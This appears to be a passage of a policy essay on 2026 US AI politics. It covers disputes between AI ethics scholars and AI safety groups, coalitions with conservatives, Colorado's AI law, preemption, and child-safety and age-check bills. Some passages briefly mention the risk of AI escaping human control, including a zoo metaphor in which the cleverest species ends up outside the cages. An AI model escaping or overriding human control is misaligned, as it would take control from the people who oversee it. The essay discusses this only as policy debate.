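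Someone who accepts this account would not be surprised that AI safety groups look for partners on the right. Maréchal describes the 2026 primaries as a contest between "two rival TESCREAL camps", the accelerationists aligned with Trump and the effective altruists worried about extinction. On this view, both camps care more about a future full of superior minds than about people living now, so neither would give up much by working with politicians who threaten civil rights. That conclusion follows naturally from Gebru and Torres's argument, though they do not appear to have drawn it about Bannon or Hawley themselves.

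Geoffrey Miller's talk to the National Conservatism conference is the best evidence for the scholars' objection. He warned about how fast immigrants and AI systems multiply, in terms close to the older language of eugenics. Miller also signed the Declaration, but so did hundreds of others, and he gave the talk on his own behalf.

The conservatives fit the TESCREAL theory badly, and it explains an alliance between AI developers and Andreessen much better than one between Tegmark and Bannon. Joe Allen built his career on attacking transhumanism, the T in the acronym, and Bannon despises technology billionaires partly because they want to live forever. The preamble to the Declaration criticizes an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself", and a later principle is that nobody should design AI systems that would deserve legal personhood. A movement that wanted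 posthuman successors would not want to publish either statement. Globaia, which presents Gebru and Torres's argument to general readers, also signed the Declaration, so it evidently saw no contradiction.

In an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan objects mainly that Torres treats seven sets of beliefs as a single creed. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space. Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies something real. Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Andreessen, who thinks delay kills people, disagree about nearly everything, but they share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds are nothing special and that intelligence should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal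 democracy to a medieval peasant but are still separate parties.

Torres also argues that longtermism permits harm to people alive today, because it counts the loss of trillions of future lives as far worse than the deaths of eight billion. Brennan replies that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that longtermists rarely act on theirs. Large funders in effective altruism split their money between helping present and future people. Caring about future generations can also raise the priority of climate change, which Torres cares about. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who took that number seriously should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists do not campaign for one because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone, and Brennan concludes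 that the real disagreement is about facts.

Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anyone could enforce it without the threat of force that Torres criticises in Yudkowsky's proposals. Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL argument, therefore supports roughly the same restriction as the Statement on Superintelligence, for a longer period.

The history of an idea cannot show whether it is true, so an email Bostrom once wrote has no bearing on whether advanced AI can escape human control. The history is more useful for judging what AI safety advocates would do after winning, since the Statement would let companies build superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied. Anyone who thinks the movement ranks people by intelligence has reason to ask who would benefit from that superintelligence.

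### Extinction as a distraction

Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the pause letter ignored harms already under way has since become the standard objection to AI safety campaigns. Bender repeated it in a BBC article in May 2026. She described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the companies tell the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

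Bender's point is partly about advertising. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which can impress investors and customers. In June 2025, the economist Daron Acemoglu expressed a similar view, that talk of superintelligence gives the companies a boost (Salon, 2025). Nine months later he signed the Declaration, which asks governments to prohibit superintelligence. He evidently distinguished a demand to stop the companies from the companies' own predictions.

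The tech right makes almost the same accusation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks on a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that large developers frighten governments into passing rules that only large developers can afford to follow. His colleague Michael Kratsios complained that international talks on AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. Unlike Bender, who wants different rules, Sacks concludes that there should be fewer.

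The theory explains a chief executive's warnings better than it explains the coalition. OpenAI's president helped fund the super PACs that oppose AI safety candidates, which would be odd if the warnings were useful publicity. Some warnings from inside the industry are also bad advertising. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026). Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account that had started the discussion, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Ted Cruz, who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell".

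Such statements do not prove that the danger is real, but they make it hard to dismiss as something "made up" to sell software. Bender said on the podcast that artificial superintelligence was never going to happen. Hanna rejected a claim by David Krueger, another of Sanders's panellists, that leading companies used AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate research. She objected that companies often create the benchmarks they report progress on, and that a high score on a coding test may not carry over to real work. This is a fair criticism of benchmarks, but Krueger's claim was about how the companies work, so flawed benchmarks do not show that he was wrong.

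A separate objection is that concern about extinction takes attention away from other harms, which would be a problem even if the danger were real. Hanna's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. She said it had crowded out policy on discrimination, labour protection, copyright and openness about data. A bill against discrimination by automated systems did stall that year, but the governor signed another that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Bracy, whose coalition works on these subjects in California, says it has made a lot of progress.

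Evidence from the podcast also weakens the case. Bender complained that one of the nine AI forums that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had held for his colleagues was devoted entirely to catastrophic risk. The other eight were on other subjects. A few weeks before the panel, Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, and she thought he was "really on point" about work. He was evidently able to campaign on both work and catastrophic risk in the same spring. After more than three years of warnings, extinction is also still not the public's main worry about AI.

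Legislators have less time than the public, however, and a committee that devotes its one AI bill to catastrophic risk may not write another. Hanna's argument is most persuasive here, and it also gives AI ethics scholars a reason to help draft that bill.

Maréchal, Bender and Hanna's guest, argued that talk of an AI taking over attributes all agency to an imaginary future being, and so lets the people who build, sell and profit from AI escape blame. "The problem here is people," she said. Campaigners like to compare AI with nuclear weapons, but everyone understands that people build those weapons and choose whether to use them.

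This is a real fault in some AI safety rhetoric, including the story about a zoo that Tegmark told on the panel, in which the cleverest species is the one outside the cages. The coalition's written demands are better on this point. The Declaration says AI must not serve as a "liability shield", demands that developers and deployers be legally responsible for defects, and calls for criminal penalties for some executives. One can hold a company responsible for losing control of a machine, much as one holds a chemical company responsible for an unintended explosion.

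### Gebru's case against the Future of Life Institute

Gebru's criticism is more personal. She questions whether anyone should trust the organisation behind both the Statement and the Declaration. In late December 2025, two months after the Statement appeared, she wrote that the institute had previously held that people must either build a good "machine god" or go extinct, and that it was now "rebranding as concerned citizens".

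Gebru was responding to Replacement AI, a satirical campaign for an imaginary start-up that boasts of making people obsolete and calls them "stupid, smelly, squishy". The television station KRON4 interviewed the company's "humble unpaid intern", Chase Hardin, who has the same name as the institute's communications director. When asked whether it was ethical to market an addictive chatbot to children, he suggested that parents or lawmakers might want to look into it. Gebru thought the institute had no standing to mock an ambition it had once helped promote.

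She added that cryptocurrency billionaires had given it more than $700 million. She also said that it had emailed its partners about her a couple of years earlier, after she began calling its members eugenicists. The email did not name her, but somebody who recognised the description forwarded it to her. These posts do not mention Bannon or anyone else on the right.

Gebru is right that the institute is rich, mostly because of one very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. Musk was an early donor and adviser, but not a co-founder as she says. Her account of the email is hard to assess without its text.

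The institute has changed its position, since it now keeps out the industry leaders it once welcomed. Gebru treats this change as superficial, but it could equally be sincere, and the institute has lost powerful friends over it. Yet Gebru has a point about continuity. The Statement calls for a prohibition only until superintelligence is safe and popular, so the hope of a good "machine god" remains.

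In March 2026 Gebru criticized Sanders, who had made a video about AI and privacy. She agreed that privacy was a real problem, but wrote that his job now "seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". She promised to explain what she called a long-running "corporate psyop", meaning covert corporate persuasion.

Sanders's later conduct counts against this. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that he wanted to take the future out of the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A ban on superintelligence would block what Anthropic is trying to build.

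### Scholars and campaigners who joined

The field is divided. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation is the best-known figure from AI ethics to have signed the Declaration. The Future of Life Institute lists her without giving her reasons, and Dawn also names her as an endorser. She was willing to appear on a list with Bannon and Beck in support of these principles, but her signature does not show that she expects superintelligence or approves of working with conservatives on anything else.

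Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed, as did Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, whose organisation helps families sue chatbot companies. Public Citizen and Common Cause, which campaigns for voting rights and fair elections, endorsed the text. Most of these people run organisations that lobby or go to court, where it helps to have many allies, including unusual ones. Researchers at DAIR depend less on winning votes and have less to gain from a compromise.

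Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute stands somewhere between the two groups. Speaking about the 2025 fight over the state-law moratorium, she welcomed the "much broader and more diverse coalition" that had formed in support of AI regulation, and said that real anxieties about AI were "touching people of all classes". She thought the harder question was "What is it that we do want?" She made these remarks before either the Statement or the Declaration existed, so she was not endorsing either.

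Maréchal has heard colleagues at progressive nonprofits propose working with AI safety advocates and teaching them to care as much about discrimination and poverty. They reason that the same policies would address both kinds of harm. She told Bender and Hanna that this was impossible because no policy can reduce a risk that does not exist.

Her reason for doubting the plan will not convince anyone who takes the risk seriously. A better reason is that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers only systems trained with vast computing power. A program that rejects qualified women for jobs needs a tiny fraction of that, so the bill's tests would never apply to it. But a law that makes developers liable for the harm their systems cause could help the victims of a catastrophe and, if it counts discrimination as a harm, rejected applicants too.

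Bracy thinks progressives can join without settling what AI will become. She argues that the technology is already changing society, whether or not general AI is close, and that people want to know what it will mean for their work and their families. Maréchal's view of the industry is similar. She believes its central political project is to eliminate the need for labour, and with it the economic argument for workers' rights, and the Declaration opens with a warning about a "race to replace" people in most jobs. The two texts differ more over whom to trust than over what the companies are trying to do. The colleagues Maréchal criticised could claim the Declaration's principles on monopolies, personal data and corporate liability as a partial success, though it has none on discrimination.

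## Whether civil-rights protections have been given up

Critics of AI safety groups' alliances with conservatives do not always separate three cases that call for different judgments. A group could abandon civil rights by ending work it once did on discrimination. Another group may never have worked on discrimination, so it has no such work to give up. A third may leave discrimination out of a joint text but still campaign against it elsewhere.

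The British government has clearly ended such work. Its AI Safety Institute used to study bias and misinformation as well as chemical weapons and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the institute stopped monitoring bias and misinformation, Fortune (2025) reported. The record of the American campaign groups is less clear.

### What the joint texts contain

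The Statement on Superintelligence mentions neither discrimination nor surveillance. Civil liberties appear only in a note above it on the Future of Life Institute's website, which lists losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among the dangers of a future superintelligence.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is much broader. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles, one fewer than Dawn did. One of them protects "individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association". Another lets people see, correct and delete their personal data, including what a system has inferred about them, and a third bars companies from exploiting data about their emotions. But the Future of Life Institute's text of the Declaration does not contain the words "discrimination", "bias", "equality" or "surveillance".

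In the earlier example, hiring software rejected more women than men because it marked down gaps in employment. Under the Declaration, the rejected women could see the data that the employer held about them, and the employer could not escape liability by blaming the software. If the software had harmed them, they should be able to find out why. But none of the Declaration's principles treats rejecting women at a higher rate as a harm. For that, the women would need an anti-discrimination law, which the Declaration neither calls for nor opposes.

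The People's AI Action Plan is the obvious comparison. More than 90 organisations launched it in July 2025 in response to Trump's AI plan. The organisations listed in the AI Now Institute's announcement include DAIR, EPIC, the Algorithmic Justice League, the racial-justice group Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The plan warns that companies use AI in "immigration and policing, where people's rights are routinely violated". It calls for the communities most affected to help decide where AI is used and to be able to rule out some systems altogether.

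| Subject | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | People's AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination or bias | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not named, though the plan refers to "equality" |
| Policing and immigration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named as places where AI violates rights |
| Civil liberties | In the introductory note | In the preamble and one principle | A general reference to freedom |
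| Personal data | Not mentioned | Two principles | Not mentioned |
| Superintelligence | Prohibited on two conditions | Prohibited on the same conditions | Not mentioned |

The plan does not name discrimination either. It is a short mission statement that leaves the detail to "the collective work of the many organizations" behind it. Leaving out the word is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a group has given up on civil rights. Nobody would accuse the Lawyers' Committee of that for joining the plan. The member organizations' other work shows what equality means in the plan. In its response to Trump's plan, for example, Color Of Change complained about algorithms that deny Black families homes and jobs, and called its campaign "racial justice work at its core". The Declaration's signers do not clarify its principle on liberty in the same way, because Common Cause and Steve Bannon would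 explain that principle very differently.

The AI Now Institute has also changed its emphasis. In a road map written after the 2024 election, it described a growing consensus that political power depends on addressing "the material conditions and economic interests of working people". The plan has a similar emphasis, calling for stable jobs, affordable energy and relief from technology monopolies. Some AI ethics organisations have also chosen to leave discrimination in the background, even though they were not seeking conservative support.

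Ten organisations, including Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers and Catherine Bracy's TechEquity, are on both the plan's list and the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations that endorse the Declaration. They evidently did not think that signing with Bannon meant giving up the plan. Groups whose main work is civil rights mostly did not endorse the Declaration. The Lawyers' Committee, Color Of Change and EPIC, for example, are only on the plan's list.

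### What safety groups said before 2025

The Future of Life Institute used to speak openly about discrimination. Its newsletter on the 2023 pause letter put "bias and discrimination" first in a list of AI harms. That October, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, its joint letter with Encode Justice, went further and asked Congress for a licensing system. Independent evaluators would check systems for bias and discrimination as well as for loss of control, and developers would have to show that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before releasing it.

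The groups compared this system to one that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed. Safety advocates in 2023 could therefore support a Hawley proposal and ask for discrimination tests in the same letter. The two senators' 2025 bill kept the testing but did not require a licence or mention discrimination. The institute's requests also changed over this period.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the new administration in March 2025, opens with a call to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI. Its author, Jason Van Beek, had spent 20 years working for John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. The paper recommends off-switches, antitrust enforcement, a count of jobs lost to AI and a moratorium on systems that might escape control. Neither its summary nor its list of recommendations mentions discrimination by race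 or sex.

The paper discusses bias in the administration's sense of the word. It calls for AI "free from ideological agendas" and cites Trump's January 2025 order against "engineered social agendas" in AI systems. It also asks the government to guard against anti-religious bias and to work with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to protect religious freedom. Religious discrimination is a real civil-rights issue, and advocates usually write to a government in terms it likes. But this administration also uses "ideological" to describe attempts to correct racial or sexual bias in software. The paper supports the critics' case more than any of the institute's other documents, although it does not ask Trump to weaken any anti-discrimination law.

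The Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks, never had a comparable commitment to civil-rights protections. Even so, its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, backed three measures that AI ethics researchers also wanted: legal liability for developers, more scrutiny of training data, and human oversight of automated decisions. The center noted that each measure could help against algorithmic bias, and it took two of them from an AI Now policy brief.

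The center supported these measures mainly because they "would also promote AI safety" and because agreement between the two camps would make them easier to pass. A group with this view has no reason to oppose rules against discrimination, but it also has no strong reason to defend them once they stop being useful for safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long concentrated on loss of control, so it had even less commitment to civil-rights protections to give up.

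Encode, the youth organisation that co-wrote the 2023 letter, has changed the most. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, as Encode Justice. On an older personal page, Revanur says her activism centres on fair AI, especially in criminal justice, and that the group "confronts the bias, discrimination, and surveillance" of systems such as facial recognition. In a 2022 article in The Hill, cited by InfluenceWatch, she and Marc Rotenberg urged action on an AI Bill of Rights.

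The organisation has since dropped "Justice" from its name. Encode says on its current staff page that Revanur started it because advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well", a phrase common in AI safety. The staff biographies list work on state safety laws, AI companions, sexual deepfakes and nuclear weapons, and none mentions discrimination. Encode's priorities have changed. It has not renounced its earlier views, and a small group can work on only a few issues, but a Black defendant facing a biased risk score would find less help there now than in 2021.

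### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the country's first broad state law on AI in 2024. It covered decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education, and required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects and run programmes to manage the risks. After repeated attempts to change the law, the legislature postponed it until 30 June 2026.

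On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI law. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention in a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the department's Civil Rights Division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

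The argument about disparate impact is much weaker for some remedies than for others. An employer whose software rejects too many women could set a lower pass mark for them, which treats applicants differently because of their sex, or it could stop marking applicants down for gaps in employment, which applies the same rule to everyone. A duty of reasonable care does not require the employer to choose the lower pass mark. The department has a better case against the exemption for diversity, which permits intentional unequal treatment.

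Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". Mike Davis, Bannon's ally in the moratorium fight, made the same complaint when he endorsed Blackburn's draft. At least one influential populist conservative therefore agrees with the administration and Musk's company on this subject.

AI safety groups also have connections to xAI. In its March 2025 paper, the Future of Life Institute said that Musk had funded its first research grants and was then an external adviser. It also said that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI. The paper predates the lawsuit by a year and does not show that either organisation supported it.

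Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement (Alston & Bird, 2026), and the legislature then replaced the whole law, so the court never had to decide whether the original duty was lawful. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It covers only automated systems used for important decisions about people and drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The old law had not yet taken effect, so no company had to comply with that duty.

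EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the protections that remain in the law. Companies must tell people when an automated system has played a part in a decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can correct false information and, in some cases, request human review. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

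These rights would do little for the women whom the hiring software rejected. Their employment records are accurate, so they have nothing to correct. A human reviewer might reconsider one application, but the unequal treatment shows up only when somebody compares the results for hundreds of men and women, which the new law no longer requires the employer to do. The women could still sue under older discrimination laws if they found out about the pattern.

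The safety groups' conservative partners are not to blame for this outcome. Polis, a Democrat, had signed the 2024 law with reservations, and he supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress. In October 2025 he set up a working group, which published its proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The proposal came out weeks before xAI sued, so neither the lawsuit nor the Justice Department's intervention can explain its contents. Trump's December 2025 order, which threatened states with lawsuits, may have added to the pressure, but the group was already at work.

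After the repeal, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case could still delay the new law, although EPIC thought the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules and that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

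### Whether leaving a subject out is neutral

People who defend the Declaration can say that a coalition built around one issue has to leave out what its members disagree about. Endorsing disparate impact would probably have lost Bannon's support, and condemning "woke AI" would probably have lost Meredith Whittaker's. Conservatives also gave things up, since the text does not call for audits for anti-conservative bias, visa restrictions or a technology blockade of China. Hardin's release presents the Declaration as a set of shared principles, and signers remain free to campaign for anything else.

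The critics' best answer is that the two sides gave up unequal amounts. Conservatives who dislike efforts to correct bias lose little when the Declaration omits their complaint, because the federal government already acts on it. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Justice Department then went to court against Colorado, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with such state laws. The commission warned that these companies risked deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. No federal agency is doing the equivalent for the Lawyers' Committee's side, and the government's policy continues when both sides agree to leave discrimination out of the Declaration.

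This is a good argument, and it applies more strongly to the Declaration than to the Statement. The Statement makes a single demand about superintelligence, and nobody expects that to cover hiring software. The Declaration lists 33 principles, which extend to addictive chatbots and the professional duties of AI therapists, so its omission of discrimination is harder to excuse. It could have said that AI must not discriminate unlawfully because of race, sex or religion. Even Dhillon claims to be defending equal protection, so conservatives would have found that sentence difficult to reject. The sentence would have obscured the disagreement about disparate impact, but the Declaration's language about liberty and shared prosperity also obscures disagreements.

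The omission is limited evidence, however. The Declaration does not ask any government to repeal a civil-rights law, and the organisations that signed both texts have not stopped working on discrimination. If a signer later gave up state protections in return for a federal safety law, that would be more serious than omitting a word.

### The preemption bargain

Such a trade is possible because the two camps want different things from a federal law. Congress could, for example, give the government power to stop the release of dangerous models and, in exchange, override every state law written specifically for AI. Safety groups would lose the frontier laws of California and New York but gain a stronger federal one. The Lawyers' Committee would get nothing for its clients and could no longer push for laws like Colorado's original one in other states.

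Civil-rights groups have opposed federal preemption of state laws. The launch statement for the People's AI Action Plan described the 2025 moratorium as the industry's attempt to gain immunity from those laws. S.T.O.P. (2025), a privacy and civil-rights group in New York, warned that preemption would increase discrimination in employment, housing and policing. EPIC says it strongly supports states' power to protect their residents.

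Safety groups have also opposed preemption, but for different reasons. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel 2025), the Future of Life Institute's policy director criticised AI companies for lobbying to override the states while talking publicly about safety. Encode's co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, takes credit for helping to defeat federal provisions that would have undermined "state-level AI safety regulations". Discrimination laws also benefited, but Gandhi does not give them as his reason for opposing the provisions.

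In a late May interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur credited the defence of state laws to an alliance of "family-first conservatives", mothers who had lost children, and singers and actors who feared voice cloning. Her list did not include civil-rights groups, although hundreds of public-interest organisations had opposed the moratorium. She said the other side had never offered a framework that satisfied any important part of the coalition or got "anyone to peel".

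Lawmakers' offers to safety groups improved after Revanur spoke to Qureshi. The House draft of June and the Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating by September both paired federal safety rules with limits on state AI laws. The Senate talks stalled without a published text, so safety groups never had to decide whether to accept that trade. Revanur also told Qureshi that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will not trade for support. Because those lines are internal, other members of the coalition cannot tell whether they cover state discrimination laws.

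The past positions of these groups suggest that some would be tempted to accept the loss of a hiring law in return for control over the most dangerous models. Those who think extinction is a serious possibility would have a moral argument for doing so. They could also argue that older discrimination laws would survive, since even the White House's framework would let states keep laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. But those laws depend on victims finding out that they were discriminated against, while Colorado's original law required companies to look for discrimination themselves.

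Congress could make a narrower trade by overriding only state rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and stating that state discrimination laws remain in force. Blackburn's December plan proposed roughly that override for frontier safety. Under this trade, safety groups would get the same federal tests, and people rejected by hiring software would keep their state protections.

A safety group that wanted to answer the charge of abandonment could promise now to oppose any bill without that clause. The promise might make it harder to pass an AI bill in 2027, because some of the Republican senators whose votes it will need may want to eliminate state rules on algorithmic discrimination.

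## Child-safety bills, age checks and the risk to minorities

Child protection hardly divides left from right, unlike discrimination law. In 2024 the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, as part of a larger package, by 91 votes to 3, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. In April 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, and Florida's Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" by 37 votes to 1, as Costeines (2026) reports in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*. AI safety groups that want to work with conservatives find it easiest on this issue, and Humans First campaigned for the Florida bill at its first town halls.

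Critics fear that child-safety bills could force adults to identify themselves to technology companies and give officials hostile to gay and transgender people power over what young people see online. Each fear is much better founded for some of the three bills than for others.

### What the bills require

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), or KOSA, is mainly about social media. It covers online platforms, games, messaging apps and streaming services that people under 17 are likely to use. These companies would owe minors a duty of care when designing features that keep children online, such as endless scrolling or personalised recommendations. They would have to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation, drug sales, and depression or anxiety linked to compulsive use. The duty applies only if a reasonable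 person would have foreseen the harm and would agree that the feature contributed to it. A chatbot that simply talks to one user at a time would probably fall outside the bill.

Congress now has two versions of KOSA. On 29 June 2026 the House passed one as part of the KIDS Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes as a consolidation of several child-safety proposals. The House version would require platforms to have reasonable policies against severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and similar products, and financial deception, but it has no duty of care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, which includes the duty of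 care.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and three other bills, on chatbots, AI toys and young people's privacy, by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A fifth bill, which would have required pornography sites to check users' ages, stalled after a 15–13 vote because the committee lacked a quorum, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in mid-November some senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill.

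The substitute text of Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *GUARD Act* (2026), would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, for example by expressing affection or playing a fictional character. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human, and none could pose as a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Companies would commit a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, if they knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engaged minors in sexual exchanges or urged them towards suicide or violence.

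The US attorney general could seek the same sum for each breach of the age rules. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a breach but could not collect those penalties. States could keep any law that protects users at least as well. In late June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote, according to a critique by the technology think tank ITIF, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

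Florida's bill would require a parent's consent for a minor to have an account with a companion chatbot, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). The parent could limit the hours of use, receive a warning if the child spoke of self-harm or of hurting others, and get copies of every conversation. The state's Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general runs, could seek up to $50,000 per violation, and a child could recover up to $10,000 in damages.

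The Florida bill died in the state House in March. The state Senate passed it again in a special session the next month, but the House refused to take it up (Bloomberg Government, *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session*, 2026). The Trump administration had contacted the Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, to discourage the bill, according to News From The States' *Florida's AI Bill of Rights*. In September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties against companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026).

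### How an age check would work

Both versions of KOSA contain a clause saying they do not require age verification. The Congressional Research Service warns that some companies might check ages anyway to be sure they comply. The House version gives them more reason to, because it covers minors whose age a company "should have known".

Spitfire News argued that Florida's bill would probably require some form of mass surveillance, though the bill's staff analysis doesn't specify how ages would be checked. It also saw a contradiction at the Humans First meeting in New York, where almost everyone raised a hand to show that they worried about mass surveillance, while the organisers supported the bill. Joe Allen, who often warns about surveillance, dismissed the backlash against age checks.

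Only Hawley's bill would make age checks compulsory. Suppose a 34-year-old woman has talked to an AI companion for a year, lately about leaving her husband. On the day the law took effect, the company would have to freeze her account until she proved she was an adult. Entering a birth date would not be enough. She could show government identification, or the company could rely on a check that her bank, her app store or the maker of her phone's operating system had already made.

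The bill allows any other "commercially reasonable" method, which could include software that estimates age from a photograph. Maréchal objects that such software is inaccurate for many people and collects images of their faces, which they can never change. The company would have to repeat the check periodically.

The company could store the woman's data itself or hire a contractor, and both would have to follow the same rules. They could collect only what they needed, would have to encrypt the data when they sent it, and could not sell it or share it with anyone else. But the bill sets no date for deleting the data, and they could keep it for as long as was reasonably necessary to verify her age or "maintain compliance". A company has a reason to keep records if it has to recheck its users and may have to prove to the attorney general that it did.

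One danger of age checks is that users' identity photographs can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. The contractor handled customer service, so a careful age-checking system at sign-up would not have protected those photographs.

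Government agencies could also obtain the data, and Maréchal points out that they buy information from data brokers that they would otherwise need a subpoena to get. Hawley's bill would prevent this for age-check data, because it forbids selling or sharing them. But it has no such rule for the woman's conversations, and no special protection against court orders. If the company had tied her account to her legal name, an investigator who obtained the conversations would already know whose they were.

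A yes-or-no proof of age would remove much of this risk. The woman's bank or app store would confirm that she was over 18 without sharing her name, birth date or photograph. Someone who broke into the chatbot company's age records would learn only that the account belonged to an adult. The bank or app store would still have her details, and might learn which service had asked about her unless the system hid this. People without accepted identification would still have difficulty proving their age.

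Hawley's bill would permit this method but not require it, and Maréchal expects many companies to choose whatever is simplest and cheapest unless the law stops them. An amendment requiring this method could therefore answer much of the privacy objection without making children less safe. It would not help a 16-year-old who wanted to use an AI companion, because the proof would correctly identify him as a minor.

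### Blackburn's words and the fear of hostile officials

The bill's critics were already worried about officials hostile to LGBTQ people before its chief sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, made remarks that they could quote. She was speaking in a 2023 video interview with the Family Policy Alliance, a conservative Christian group. Techdirt's *Marsha Blackburn Makes It Clear* (2023), an article by an opponent of the bill, gives a transcript. Asked which issue conservatives should act on first, she began with "protecting minor children from the transgender and this culture and that influence". She continued, "And I would add to that watching what's happening on social media," and then described KOSA and its duty of care. She said social media was "where children are being indoctrinated".

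Blackburn's legislative director replied on X that these were "two separate issues being taken out of context" and that KOSA would not "target or censor any individual or community", in a post quoted in The New Republic's *The GOP Has a Plan for “Online Safety”*. The aide has a point, since "I would add to that" does introduce a second subject. But Blackburn went straight from the duty of care to children who click on something and find themselves "inundated with it", and the only influence she had named was transgender people, so a listener could reasonably conclude that she expected the bill to help with both. Erin in the Morning's *Senator Admits "Kids Online Safety Act" Will Target Trans Content Online*, which first drew attention to the remark, goes too far in treating it as an admission, because she did not say that the bill would remove such material.

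Whatever a sponsor hopes the bill will do, its text forbids any government body to enforce the duty of care on the basis of a user's viewpoint. It also doesn't require companies to stop minors from deliberately searching for anything, so a platform can show advice on being transgender to a 15-year-old who looks it up.

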